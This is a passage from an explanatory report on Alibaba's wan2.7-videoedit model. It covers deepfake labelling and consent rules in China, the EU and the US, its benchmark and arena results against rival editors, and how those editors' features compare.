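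Unlike the above, the Deep Synthesis Provisions give the actor a say, at least on paper. A provider whose service edits faces or voices must prompt its users to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent, but it does not have to check whether they have done so.

### The European Union's rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides transparency obligations between the provider, here Alibaba, and the deployer, here the advertiser. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Providers of systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that day that the marking duty and a ban on intimate deepfakes had taken effect.

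A July amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027. It did not change the substance of the transparency duties, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains.

**What Alibaba has to do.** The EU AI Act covers providers outside the EU if people use their output there. Providers must mark generated or manipulated content in a machine-readable form and make a means of detection available. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) says that a video with sound needs marks on both the picture and the audio. The visible "AI生成" text would not be enough alone. If the editor's files have no hidden mark, then since 2 December Alibaba has not met the marking requirement for output used in the EU.

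The Act exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. Removing a hum from the soundtrack should therefore be exempt, but changing "ten" to "five" should not, because it alters the meaning. In closed production workflows, including advertising, only the final output needs the mark, not the rejected versions.

As the deployer, the advertiser must tell viewers that a video is a deepfake by the time they first see it. Alibaba's hidden mark does not meet this requirement. Under the Commission's definition, content is a deepfake if it closely resembles its subject, the subject exists or plausibly could exist, and the content would falsely appear authentic. This applies even if the advertiser does not intend to deceive anyone.

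The cook passes the first two tests, but the third is less clear. The first three rows of the table are examples from the guidelines, as reported in *When marketing meets GenAI*, an article by the law firm Bird & Bird. The last two rows are inferences from them.

| Advertisement | Deepfake? |
|---|---|
| AI-generated video of a celebrity influencer promoting something | Yes |
| Real car against an AI-generated background | No, if the ad does not mislead about the car |
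| Mice arguing about cheese | No |
| Celebrity, appearing as herself, given new praise for the soup | Almost certainly |
| Unknown actor, playing a cook, says "five" instead of "ten" | Arguable |

Viewers would take the celebrity's praise as her own opinion. They know the cook is reading a script, and both versions of his line come from the same scriptwriter. But they would assume he really spoke the words, and the guidelines count a person's voice and performance among the things a deepfake can imitate. If the soup actually takes ten minutes, the new line also misleads people about the product, which EU consumer law prohibits whether or not AI is used.

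Disclosure rules are lighter for films. The European Commission considers special effects and technical post-processing in standard film production unlikely to mislead an audience. If a film does contain a deepfake, such as a digitally younger actor, it must disclose this, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. According to Bird & Bird, content that is purely and recognisably commercial cannot use this lighter rule. An advertisement may qualify if it is evidently creative or fictional, but the Commission interprets that condition strictly.

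If the line needs a label, the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives guidance on its design and placement. For video, it calls for the letters "AI" at the beginning and, where possible, at regular intervals. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* notes that the advertiser also has to take reasonable steps to get the label to viewers, for example through its contracts with distributors. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, so labelling the soup advertisement would probably cost less than disputing whether it needs a label.

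The EU rules are weaker than China's in one important respect, because the AI Act does not treat someone who makes a deepfake for personal, non-professional reasons as a deployer, even if they post it on social media. A private person who fakes a neighbour's confession therefore has no duty to label it under the Act, although the advertiser may have to label a corrected cooking time. Other laws, such as defamation, may still apply, and the file should contain the provider's hidden mark.

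### The actor's consent in the United States

For actors in the US, the rules depend largely on the contract. Under the terms that the performers' union SAG-AFTRA agreed with film and television studios after its 2023 strike, a producer needs an actor's consent to digitally alter a recorded performance and must describe the change in reasonably specific terms.

The exceptions are broad. The producer needs no consent if the performance stays substantially as scripted, performed or recorded. The terms also exempt listed post-production work, including noise reduction, adjustments to dialogue, and changes to lips and voice for foreign-language versions. A studio could argue that replacing "ten" with "five" only adjusts dialogue. It would have more trouble arguing this about a new confession that changes the scene, though the terms do not draw an exact line.

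That agreement ran until June 2026 and did not cover commercials, which have a separate union contract. It shows how the industry has separated alteration from ordinary post-production, but it does not settle the advertiser's case. A non-union actor's protection depends on what he signed. It is sensible to get his written agreement to the exact new line, especially since a general release signed before the shoot may not cover synthetic speech.

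### Should ordinary post-production need a label?

One argument for strict labelling is that unmarked AI clips easily fool people. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) describes Wang Hao, a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou who posted an AI-generated video of his "new Maybach" in August 2025. He received congratulations, as well as calls from "old friends" asking for loans. He actually drove a van worth less than a tenth as much. Wang thought people would not have believed the clip a month later, when the labelling rules were in force. Xinhua is China's state news agency and had reason to choose a story that made the rules look good, but the mistake is believable.

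A broad rule is also easy to follow. If every synthetic line needs a label, the advertiser does not have to guess whether viewers will see the cook as a character or a real person.

Broadcasters and other businesses have instead argued for less labelling. The *Joint Letter To EVP Virkkunen AI Labelling and Transparency Guidelines* (2026), sent to the European Commission about its draft guidelines, warned of "systemic over-labelling" and asked the Commission to exempt minor changes of content as well as technical ones. It also objected to judging a clip by its effect on the most easily misled viewer. If most advertisements carry an "AI" label for trivial reasons, viewers may well stop noticing it on advertisements with important changes.

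*What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) points out that photographs have never been objective, since the lens, lighting and camera position can completely change how an object looks. Film-makers have also long replaced dialogue by cutting to the back of an actor's head and dubbing in new words, sometimes in another person's voice, and they don't have to label the change. A labelling rule that applies only to AI can therefore treat two equally misleading advertisements differently.

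That is a good argument against labelling every use of AI, but a weaker one for exempting edits that change what someone says. The old methods need a suitable shot and a convincing voice, and they rarely work on a face in close-up, whereas wan2.7-videoedit needs a sentence of text. Changing a person's words can also alter what they appear to believe or promise, which colour correction and noise removal normally do not.

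The final guidelines gave the industry part of what it asked for by taking account of what the audience expects and allowing small changes that hardly affect whether viewers believe a clip. But Bird & Bird reports that a clip still counts as a deepfake even if it would mislead only children, elderly people or others who are easier to deceive, provided they are part of the foreseeable audience. A soup advertisement on daytime television has many such viewers.

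## How well does it edit in tests?

Two published tests have compared wan2.7-videoedit, listed as Wan2.7, with other editing models. It ranked at or near the top in both but still made many mistakes. In the larger test, it made 57% of the requested changes with no fault that the judge could find. In the other, its edits from text alone averaged 3.3 out of 5.

### Several edits in one request

The larger test is *CoVEBench*, which researchers at Nanjing University and the video company Kuaishou published in June 2026. They designed it to test realistic requests, which often combine several changes. The test has 416 source videos and 626 instructions, which average 45 words and about three edits each. Language models wrote the instructions, and people removed the unsuitable ones.

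One source video shows an espresso machine pouring coffee into a glass cup against a black background. The instruction is to turn the background into a white wall, add a double-walled glass cup on each side of the first, fill both new cups with espresso and crema, and leave everything else unchanged.

Such edits are often graded by measuring how well the finished video matches a text description. In a test of eight open models, these scores ranged only from 22.1 to 23.3, and VACE scored higher than ReCo, which completed more than twice as many edits. Most of the frame matches the description whether or not the edit worked, so a model can score well even if it changes very little.

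*CoVEBench* therefore uses a checklist of 9,990 questions, or about 16 per instruction. Alibaba's multimodal language model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B watches the videos and answers them. The questions fall into three groups:

- **Following instructions:** Are there exactly three glass cups on the tray?
- **Realism:** Is any cup floating in the air or badly blurred?
- **Preservation:** How well has the machine kept its metallic look, from 1 to 10?

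The main score is **union accuracy**, which counts an edit as a success only if the judge gives the right answer to every question about following the instruction and about realism. The edit that adds cups has four such questions: whether there are three cups, whether they stand in a row, whether all are double-walled, and whether any is floating or blurred. An edit that adds three good cups but places one slightly out of line gets zero, the same as an edit that adds no cups.

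The table gives the scores, out of 100, for both closed models and five of the eight open ones.

| Model | Union accuracy | Following instructions | Realism | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.7 (closed) | 56.89 | 82.02 | 79.97 | 87.90 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 (closed) | 55.18 | 76.54 | 84.52 | 92.73 |
| OmniWeaving | 30.14 | 57.18 | 61.75 | 85.05 |
| Kiwi | 29.03 | 53.90 | 56.13 | 79.51 |
| Ditto | 26.50 | 49.45 | 60.69 | 58.02 |
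| Lucy | 26.01 | 50.85 | 58.68 | 86.13 |
| VACE | 9.69 | 22.92 | 41.35 | 81.73 |

Union accuracy is much lower than the other scores because a single error fails the whole edit. If an edit had two questions about the instruction and one about realism, and Wan2.7's errors were independent, it would pass all three 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.80 = 54% of the time, close to its actual score.

If each of three edits in a request had a 57% chance of success, all three would succeed only about 18% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because some clips are easier than others for every edit. Even so, a user who asks for three changes can expect a fault in at least one of them more often than not.

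Wan2.7's lead over the open models is far too large to be luck, but its 1.7-point lead over HappyHorse 1.0 could be. The test has about 1,900 edits, so the choice of instructions alone could move either score by about two points.

The two closed models have roughly equal overall accuracy but different weaknesses. Wan2.7 is better at doing what the user asked, while HappyHorse 1.0 is better at making the result look natural and leaving the rest of the clip unchanged. HappyHorse is also an Alibaba model, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

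Wan2.7's preservation score works out to 8.8 out of 10. On the judge's scale, 9 and 10 mean that things look practically unchanged, while 7 and 8 mean that their shapes visibly warp. Lucy scores nearly the same as Wan2.7 but completes fewer than half as many edits, and a model that changes little can preserve a video more easily. HappyHorse is therefore the more useful comparison, and its higher score suggests that Wan2.7 changes more than it has to.

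VACE's last place says little about how far Alibaba's editors have improved, because VACE works from masks and descriptions rather than commands.

### Which edits go wrong?

Besides camera and motion edits, changes to subjects were also harder than background and style edits, even for the closed models. *CoVEBench* lists exact scores by type only for the eight open models. The table shows the best union accuracy that any of them achieved:

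| Type of edit | Best open model | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Style | OmniWeaving | 88% |
| Background | OmniWeaving | 80% |
| Visual effects | Ditto | 66% |
| Adding a subject | OmniWeaving | 61% |
| Removing a subject | ICVE | 59% |
| Replacing a subject | ReCo | 52% |
| Changing a subject's attributes | OmniWeaving | 50% |
| Position | OmniWeaving and ReCo | 38% |
| Motion | ICVE | 32% |
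| Camera | ICVE | 23% |

The bottom three rows are mostly non-aligned edits. Even the best open model for camera edits fails at more than three out of four. Wan2.7 presumably does better than the open models on every type of edit, but its results probably vary similarly, with style changes well above its 57% average and camera changes well below.

The researchers also examined the errors of Wan2.7 and four open models (OmniWeaving, Kiwi, Ditto and InsV2V) on the same 100 cases. They counted incomplete edits, damage to parts of the video that should have stayed the same, impossible physics, and loss of photographic realism. The open models' main problem was failing to carry out the instruction. Closed models carried out instructions more often, although their completion rate fell sharply on the most complex requests, and their edits frequently broke the laws of physics or looked pasted on.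 Wan2.7 was the only closed model in this analysis, so these findings presumably describe its performance.

Complex requests can fail. In one test, a man is sitting on a balcony with a laptop, and the instruction is to make him stand up and lean against a pillar, move him to the far left, remove the laptop and hold the camera still. Wan2.7 did not clearly get him to stand and lean, left some camera movement, and produced ghostly trails around his body. HappyHorse 1.0 moved him across the balcony but did not make him stand or lean, or keep the camera still. Most of the open models did far worse. Kiwi's man was barely recognisable as human, and many of the models could not even remove the laptop.

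### Is it better to ask for everything at once?

Someone who wants three changes can put them all in one instruction, or make the first change, upload the result and ask for the next. *CoVEBench* compared the two approaches:

| | All at once | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Union accuracy | 30.63% | 23.70% |
| Following instructions | 56.56% | 48.68% |
| Realism | 56.48% | 51.62% |

Making the edits one at a time was worse on every measure. Later edits often overwrote earlier ones, and each pass added faults that made the next edit harder.

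*CoVEBench* does not name the model or models used in this comparison. They are almost certainly open models, because the scores are close to OmniWeaving's and Kiwi's and about half of Wan2.7's. Wan2.7 preserves video better than most open models, so a second pass with it might do less harm.

In a separate analysis of InsV2V, Kiwi and Lucy, accuracy fell with more edits per instruction, longer instructions and longer source videos. This is consistent with the first comparison, because each extra request makes the others less likely to succeed, but sending the whole clip through the model again does more damage.

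Wan2.7 users will probably do best to start with a single instruction that covers every edit. If one part fails, they could try rewording the instruction and running it on the original clip before they try to repair the edited one. The analysis also suggests that 57% understates how well Wan2.7 handles a simple request, such as changing a jacket, because the average test instruction asks for three edits.

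### Does the judge model agree with people?

Human evaluators answered the checklist questions for 100 cases from Wan2.7 and Kiwi. The judge gave the same answer more than 93% of the time. Some agreement would happen by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The result was 0.84, which is high. It implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 56% of the questions. When the researchers repeated the test on OmniWeaving and Kiwi, the scores changed by no more than half a point.

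Judge models have not always done this well. Jiang, Ku and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, who built the open voting platform GenAI-Arena, found in 2024 that the best judge model matched people's votes only 49% of the time. The models have improved since, but checking whether there are three cups on a tray is also much easier than deciding which of two videos is better.

The judge's answers differ from people's on up to 7% of questions, and the scores of Wan2.7 and HappyHorse 1.0 are too close for it to establish which is better. Union accuracy magnifies the judge's errors, because one wrong answer can turn a success into a failure.

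The judge and the top two editors in the table are all Alibaba models. Favouritism is unlikely to explain the editors' lead, because the check against human answers included Wan2.7's edits and Wan2.7 leads the best open model by almost 27 points.

### ByteDance's benchmark

ByteDance built Bernini-Bench to test its own editing model, Bernini. The benchmark's 300 cases include ten for each of 22 types of text-only edit, and presumably ten for each of the eight types that ByteDance also tested with a reference image. Some types, such as shifting the camera's focus or showing the consequences of an event, are rare in other tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored the results from 1 to 5. A 3 means a partly successful edit with noticeable faults, and a 4 means one that would satisfy most users.

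The scores in *Bernini* for edits from text alone are:

| Text only | Wan2.7 | Bernini | Kling O3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.30 | 3.49 | 3.05 |
| Following instructions | 3.57 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
| Preservation | 3.11 | 3.65 | 3.09 |
| Visual quality | 3.56 | 3.52 | 3.44 |

With a reference image, they are:

| With a reference image | Wan2.7 | Bernini | Kling O3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.58 | 3.55 | 3.14 |
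| Following instructions | 3.82 | 3.86 | 3.41 |
| Preservation | 3.48 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Match to the reference image | 3.62 | 3.67 | 3.61 |
| Visual quality | 3.43 | 3.30 | 3.30 |

Wan2.7 and Bernini score almost the same except on preservation, where Wan2.7 is more than half a point behind when editing from text alone. It also scores lower on preservation than UniVideo, an older research model that scored 3.30 for preservation but only 2.44 overall.

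With a reference image, Wan2.7 preserves the source video better than Bernini does. *Bernini* says in its text that Bernini preserves it best here too, but that sentence is probably left over from an earlier version. Scores from May 2026 on Wizwand's *Video Editing on Bernini RV2V*, a page that collects benchmark results, put Bernini ahead of Wan2.7 by 3.51 to 3.48. ByteDance's later version of Bernini follows instructions better but preserves less of the source, another example of the conflict between these two goals.

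Bernini's overall lead on text-only edits also depends on GPT-5.4, which rewrote its instructions and graded the results. Without the rewriting, Bernini scored lower than Wan2.7. Wan2.7 also has a rewriter, so using one is reasonable, but the test compares complete systems rather than just their editing models.

ByteDance also reduced the videos from Wan2.7 and Kling O3 to 480p and 16 frames per second, to match Bernini's. This makes the edits themselves easier to compare, but it removes the advantage of Wan2.7's 1080p output, which users would notice.

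ByteDance warns that judge models miss small distortions and unnatural details, and it treats the visual quality scores as a rough guide, so it also had people compare the edits side by side. These reviewers rated Bernini about level with Wan2.7 overall, but clearly better at preservation.

ByteDance's example clips show what these faults look like. Wan2.7 left a white tiger's movement unchanged when asked to change it. It distorted a puppy while changing the animal's motion, and it added an unrequested blue seat cushion when it added a person beside two girls. It failed to preserve the tea and tea leaves when it changed the material of a teacup, and it changed the lighting of the whole video when it edited a girl's hairstyle. It also failed to move the focus from the foreground to a girl in the background, although gmt8press lists focus changes among the editor's abilities. ByteDance chose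 these clips to show Bernini at its best, so they do not show how common Wan2.7's faults are.

### How preference scores work

Judge models can count objects such as cups, but they are less reliable at judging whether an edit looks right. Many rankings therefore rely on people, who watch two edits of the same clip and choose the better one without knowing which model made each. A formula turns the votes into a score for each model.

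The Bradley-Terry formula gives each model a strength, s. The chance that model A beats model B is:

P = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts each one to a more readable scale:

score = 400 × log₁₀(s) + 1000

An average model scores 1000. As with Elo scores in chess, a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%, and a 400-point lead means 91%.

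The scoring formula accounts for the strength of a model's opponents, since a model can win more often just by meeting weaker ones. AIgazine's *Grok Imagine Breaks Into Top 3 on Video Editing Arena Leaderboard* describes a ranking from the voting site DesignArena in which xAI's Grok Imagine had the highest win rate, 66%, but only the third-highest score, with 1253 points to Kling O1 Edit's 1278 and Runway Aleph's 1256.

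Only score differences within the same ranking are meaningful, because each site sets its own baseline and tests its own group of models. A score of 1250 on one site may be better or worse than 1050 on another.

### The top three in ByteDance's arena

ByteDance ran a blind vote of this kind, called EditingArena. An annotator describes a scene, and a video generator makes the source video. The annotator then writes any editing instruction. Two randomly chosen models carry it out, and the results appear side by side in random order. The annotator votes for one or calls a tie, and only then learns which models they were.

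Random order matters because voters can favour one side of the screen. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the update log of a large public voting site, reports a bias towards the answer on the left in some of the site's votes.

*Bernini* gives these results:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Wins–losses–ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 1080 | 1020–1150 | 56–32–0 |
| Bernini | 1044 | 986–1105 | 57–39–0 |
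| Wan2.7 | 1034 | 970–1097 | 40–30–1 |
| Grok Imagine | 964 | 906–1019 | 40–48–1 |
| Kling v3 Omni (standard) | 878 | 810–933 | 32–76–2 |

The table is based on 227 votes, only 71 of which involved Wan2.7. Wan2.7's interval runs from 970 to 1097, so it might win anywhere from 46% to 64% of its contests against an average opponent. The intervals of the top three all overlap between 1020 and 1097, so their order could easily change with another few hundred votes.

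Bernini leads Wan2.7 by ten points, which implies an expected win rate of 51.4%. Confirming a difference that small would take about 4,600 votes between the two models. Wan2.7 won nine of their 16 direct comparisons.

HappyHorse 1.0's win over Wan2.7, by 14 votes to 5, looks more decisive but could still be due to chance. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time, and the table has ten pairs of models, so one such result is not surprising. HappyHorse may well be better, though, since it also scored higher on realism and preservation in *CoVEBench*, and voters can see both qualities.

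The votes are enough to distinguish Wan2.7 from Kling, since their intervals don't overlap. Wan2.7 also beat Grok Imagine in nine of ten votes, but that is a very small sample, and their intervals overlap.

There are other reasons for caution. Every source video was AI-generated, and real footage may be harder to edit convincingly. The annotators wrote in Chinese, which may suit some models better than others. Bernini's videos were 480p and its rivals' were 720p, so an observant voter might have guessed which was which. The lower resolution could also have lost Bernini votes.

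### Who ran the tests, and which rivals are missing?

Both tests come from companies that compete with Alibaba. *CoVEBench* has ten authors, three of whom work on Kuaishou's Kling team, which makes a rival editor. The paper does not test Kling, so Kling could get neither an inflated score nor a bad one. It also leaves out Grok Imagine, Runway's Aleph and ByteDance's Seedance. Wan2.7's first place therefore means that it beat eight open models and narrowly outscored another model from Alibaba.

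ByteDance had a more direct interest, since it designed both Bernini-Bench and EditingArena to show what Bernini can do. But it published several results that don't favour Bernini, including HappyHorse's first place and Wan2.7's small lead with reference images. HappyHorse and Grok Imagine appear in the arena but not in the benchmark's table. Neither the arena nor the benchmark includes Aleph or ByteDance's own commercial model, Seedance.

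Two tests with different clips, instructions and judges point to weak preservation in Wan2.7, at least in edits without a reference image. ByteDance had a competitive reason to emphasise this weakness, but rivalry does not easily explain it, because in *CoVEBench* the model that preserves video better is Alibaba's own HappyHorse 1.0.

Neither test covers speech, so they don't check Alibaba's claims about matching lip movements to speech and preserving voices. *CoVEBench* instructs its judge to ignore all sound, and Bernini-Bench's categories are visual.

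A ranking can depend heavily on which models are tested. *VEFX Bench* scores video editors on following instructions, visual quality and preservation. On its May 2026 leaderboard, Kling o3 Omni came first out of ten systems with 3.057, while a related Kling model came last in EditingArena. The test included Wan2.6, which has no dedicated editing model, but not Wan2.7, so it does not show how Kling o3 Omni and Wan2.7 compare. *VEFX Bench* also found that every model was better at producing a clean picture than at doing what the user asked. In *CoVEBench*, Wan2.7 was one of only two models that were better at doing what the user asked.

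### Public leaderboards

Public voting sites have little information on Wan2.7's editor, though they have no editing model of their own to promote and collect many more votes than ByteDance did.

Arena's log has no entry for Wan2.7's editor in its video editing ranking, but Arena may still have ranked it, since the log also omits the ranking's launch. The ranking opened in March 2026 with Grok Imagine first and Kling o3 Pro second, according to VO3 AI's *2026's Top 2 AI Video Models Revealed*. Arena logged the addition of HappyHorse 1.0 on 14 April, Seedance 2.0 a week later and Wan3.0 on 27 August. It added Wan2.7's text-to-video and image-to-video models to other rankings in May and June.

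OpenClawEco's *Alibaba's Wan2.7 Video Generation Model Tops DesignArena Rankings, Significantly Outperforms Grok Imagine* reports that Wan2.7 ranked first for video editing on DesignArena with 1334 points, 68 more than Grok Imagine. That lead implies an expected win rate of about 60% against Grok Imagine. The report is second-hand and dates from soon after the launch, and the reliability of the lead depends on how many votes were cast. The ranking is consistent with EditingArena's results, which also show that people tend to prefer Wan2.7's edits to Grok Imagine's.

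Wan2.7's successor, Wan3.0, has a more certain result. Atlas Cloud's *Wan 3.0 Tops the Video Edit Arena* reports that in August 2026 Wan3.0 led the ranking for video editing with sound at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It scored 1,189 points, plus or minus 7, from 5,225 votes. Wan2.7's margin of error in EditingArena was about 64 points. Wan3.0 had 74 times as many votes, which accounts for most of the difference because margins shrink roughly with the square root of the number of votes. Atlas Cloud sells access to AI models and benefits from interest in new ones, but the votes come from Artificial Analysis.

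Thousands of votes are not always enough to determine which model is first. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, a ranking of models that animate still images, the leader has 4,209 votes and a score of 1140, compared with 1138 for the second-place model. Artificial Analysis estimates that the leader's true rank could be anywhere from first to sixth.

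## How do rival models' editing features compare?

wan2.7-videoedit competes with editors from the American company Runway, the Chinese companies Kuaishou and ByteDance, Google and xAI, and with newer models from Alibaba itself. Most of these companies have released a new version since Wan2.7 came out in April 2026. OpenAI is no longer a competitor, because it has closed its video project Sora, according to 杨, in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*.

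The table lists the main editors by the month of their release or, for Kling 3.0 Omni, of a major editing upgrade.

| Editor | Date | Longest source video | Highest resolution | References | Can limit an edit to part of the clip | Can change spoken lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wan2.7-videoedit (Alibaba) | April 2026 | 10 s | 1080p | 4 images | No | Yes |
| Aleph 2.0 (Runway) | May 2026 | 30 s | 1080p | 5 images | Yes | Unclear |
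| Kling 3.0 Omni (Kuaishou) | June 2026 | 15 s | 4K | 4 images, plus characters and objects | Unclear | Unclear |
| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | July 2026 | 30 s | 4K | Images, video, audio | Unclear | Probably |
| Wan3.0 (Alibaba) | August 2026 | 15 s | 1080p | Images, video, audio, documents | Yes | Yes |
| Kling 4.0 (Kuaishou) | October 2026 | 30 s | 1080p, 4K announced | 15 in total | Unclear | Unclear |
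| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | November 2026 | 15 s | 4K | 10 images, 3 videos | Only in words | No |
| HappyWan (Alibaba) | December 2026 | Unclear | 1080p | 50 images, 10 videos, 10 audio files | Yes | Probably |

The limits for Aleph 2.0 come from its maker, Runway. The figures for Seedance 2.5 and the 30-second source limit for Kling 4.0 come from Runway's November 2026 price list, *API Pricing & Costs*, which includes these rival models because Runway resells them. Resellers' limits do not always match the maker's. AdGreetz's *Kling O3 Edit Video*, a product note on Kling 3.0 Omni under another name, gives a limit of ten seconds, but Atlas Cloud's *Kling 3.0 Omni Upgrade* reports that Kuaishou extended editing to 15 seconds and 4K on 17 June.

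xAI's Grok Imagine and Luma's editor are harder to compare. Runway sells access to Grok Imagine 1.5, the current version, at up to 1080p with image and audio references. Runway lists no charge for input video, so it may offer the model only for making new clips. Luma's editor scored slightly below Runway's in Liang and colleagues' tests of camera movement, subject movement and following instructions.

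### What can each editor change?

The major editors can all add, remove or replace objects and change the style or lighting. They differ mainly in camera work and speech.

Kuaishou says Kling 4.0 can change shot size and viewpoint, in a description that *快手可灵 AI Kling 4.0 将于 10 月上线，支持 4K HDR 与 30 秒视频生成* (杨, 2026) reproduces in full. Gemini Omni can also move the camera in existing footage. Artlist (2026), which resells the model, gives the example "rotate the camera so we see the subject from the left".

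Runway is less clear about camera work. Kaiber, another reseller, listed changes of perspective among the uses of the first Aleph, which did well in He and colleagues' test of shot sizes. Runway's guide to Aleph 2.0 covers effects, lighting, backgrounds, products, clothing, weather and style, but has no example of a new camera path. *Introducing Aleph 2.0 and Edit Studio* (Runway, 2026) instead emphasises how little the model changes beyond what the user asked for. Aleph 2.0 may still be able to reframe a shot, but a buyer who needs that should test it first.

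Few video-editing models are openly offered as able to change what someone says. Alibaba advertises this feature for Wan2.7 and Wan3.0, and Seedance 2.0 could already change the sound of an existing video. Google states in its documentation that Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash does not support voice editing. The model can generate speech in its own videos and add more when it extends them, so Google is probably withholding the feature rather than unable to build it. Artlist gives the risk of deepfakes as the reason.

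凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash视频模型* (2026) describes more natural speech and better lip synchronisation in version 1.2, but does not mention voice editing. Google and Alibaba seem to have weighed the same risk differently, since Google blocks voice editing while Alibaba allows it and relies on content screening and on users to get consent.

The editors also differ in how they handle the original soundtrack. AdGreetz's version of Kling 3.0 Omni keeps it unless the user turns that setting off. The first Aleph's output had the same audio as the source. Kling 4.0 always produces sound and, at least through Runway, has no audio setting. Wan2.7's "origin" setting is therefore still useful to anyone who must be certain that an edit, such as changing an actor's jacket, will keep the actor's recorded voice.

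### How much of a scene fits in one request?

Wan2.7's clearest disadvantage is probably its limit on the length of the source video. Editing a one-minute scene takes at least six requests with Wan2.7, four with Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash or Wan3.0, and two with Aleph 2.0 or Kling 4.0. Each additional request adds a join where details, such as the width of a sweater's stripes, can change.

Runway has made the most progress on this. The first Aleph handled five seconds at a time, so the same scene would have needed 12 requests. Aleph 2.0 accepts 30 seconds and can edit across cuts. If an actor appears in a wide shot, a close-up and an over-the-shoulder shot, the user can upload the whole sequence and change the actor's sweater in all three shots together. A clip with more than ten cuts returns an error. Wan2.7 users must either put several shots into one ten-second clip, which Alibaba's manual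 does not discuss, or edit each shot separately.

A model's length limit for generating video may differ from its limit for editing. Wan3.0's 30-second limit applies to new clips, not to footage that a user supplies for editing. HappyWan can generate 45 seconds of video, but it may not be able to edit a source video that long.

Resolution matters less for most users. Gemini Omni's 1080p and 4K outputs are enlarged from a smaller picture, according to Google's documentation for version 1.1, so they contain less original detail than video generated at those resolutions. Kling 3.0 Omni accepts and returns 4K video, so it is better suited to footage from a cinema camera. Aleph 2.0 is limited to 1080p but can export ProRes, a lightly compressed format that professional editors use, or a separate image for every frame. Wan2.7 returns only a compressed MP4.

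### References

Four reference images are enough for most edits like those Alibaba demonstrates, such as a new sweater or hat. Higher limits mainly help when an edit involves several people or the user wants to show a movement as well as an object.

Kling 4.0 accepts up to ten images, five videos and seven "subjects" (saved people or objects), but no more than 15 inputs in total. 杨 (2026), in *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出*, explains that the images can be storyboards or line drawings, and that a reference video can supply a performance, a camera movement or the rhythm of the story. Wan2.7 takes only one video, so a user cannot supply both the footage to edit and a clip whose camera movement it should copy. Kling 4.0 accepts enough videos for both, though Kuaishou's description doesn't show that combination.

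The limits for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash are less certain. *Gemini Omni Flash*, a guide by the software company Pletor, gives a limit of ten images and three videos of up to 15 seconds each. 凤凰网 gives a limit of three seconds for a reference video, which is more likely to be right because it matches Google's documentation for version 1.1.

Aleph 2.0 uses images as targets for the finished video, whereas Wan2.7's reference image only shows something to put into it. Cloudflare's *RunwayML Aleph 2* documents an API that lets developers attach up to five images to particular moments in the clip. For example, a picture of the street at sunset, placed at two seconds, shows what the frame should look like at that point.

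### A separate editor, or one model for everything?

wan2.7-videoedit and Aleph 2.0 are dedicated editors. Gemini Omni, Kling 4.0 and Alibaba's newer models combine editing with generation.

A combined model can extend a clip after editing it, which a dedicated editor cannot do. Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash can edit a clip and then extend it to 40 seconds, adding up to ten seconds at a time. Kling 4.0 can extend a clip to two minutes. In the Wan2.7 suite, the user would have to take the edited clip to wan2.7-i2v, which receives the editor's instruction and reference images only if the user supplies them again.

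The drawback is that the user's intent can be ambiguous. Someone who uploads a video of a dancer with a picture of a robot might want the robot added to the scene, or a new scene in which the robot performs the dance. According to Google's documentation, the user can clarify this by choosing the task in a setting, with "edit" and "extend" among the options, or by labeling each file in the prompt as a source or a reference. Google recommends relying on the prompt's wording first, because the task setting adds constraints.

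A dedicated editor reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Because wan2.7-videoedit also copies movements and camera paths into new scenes, it too must infer from the instruction whether to preserve the source video or borrow from it.

Alibaba seems to have stopped keeping editing in a separate model. Wan3.0, released four months after Wan2.7, includes editing in the main model, and HappyWan has an editing mode. Kuaishou did the same with its Omni models, which convert text, images and video into a shared representation. Neither company has published a comparison of the two designs on the same edits, so the change may have more to do with convenience than with quality.

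### Conversation and edited frames

A Wan2.7 request is a single command, and any correction means a new request.

Google designed Gemini Omni for conversational editing. After each edit, the API returns an identifier that the user can include in the next message instead of uploading the video again. In the documentation's example, the user first asks for a woman playing the violin outdoors, then asks the model to make the violin invisible. The second message does not have to describe the woman or the setting because the model retains the context.

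Editing a clip this way saves the user from starting over, but the model apparently still regenerates the whole clip, although 凤凰网 reports otherwise. According to Google's documentation, each turn produces a new video, and Runway charges for the clip's full length every time. Each turn can therefore damage something that was right before. *CoVEBench* found that step-by-step edits did worse than a single combined request, though it probably tested open models that preserve video less well. Google has not published measurements of how much a clip drifts over several turns.

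Google, like Alibaba, recommends the sentence "Keep everything else the same", but it also warns that long descriptions can cause unintended changes. One of its examples replaces a detailed description, in which a cat runs in from the right, jumps onto a man's lap and is stroked, with a short sentence. Wan2.7 does nearly the opposite. By default, a language model rewrites the user's instruction, which Alibaba recommends especially for short instructions. A prompt that works well in one editor may therefore need changes for another.

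Runway's method is to agree on a still picture first. In Edit Studio, its web app for Aleph 2.0, an edit goes like this:

1. The user selects a frame that clearly shows the thing to change.
2. An image model edits that frame from a written instruction, with a reference image if needed.
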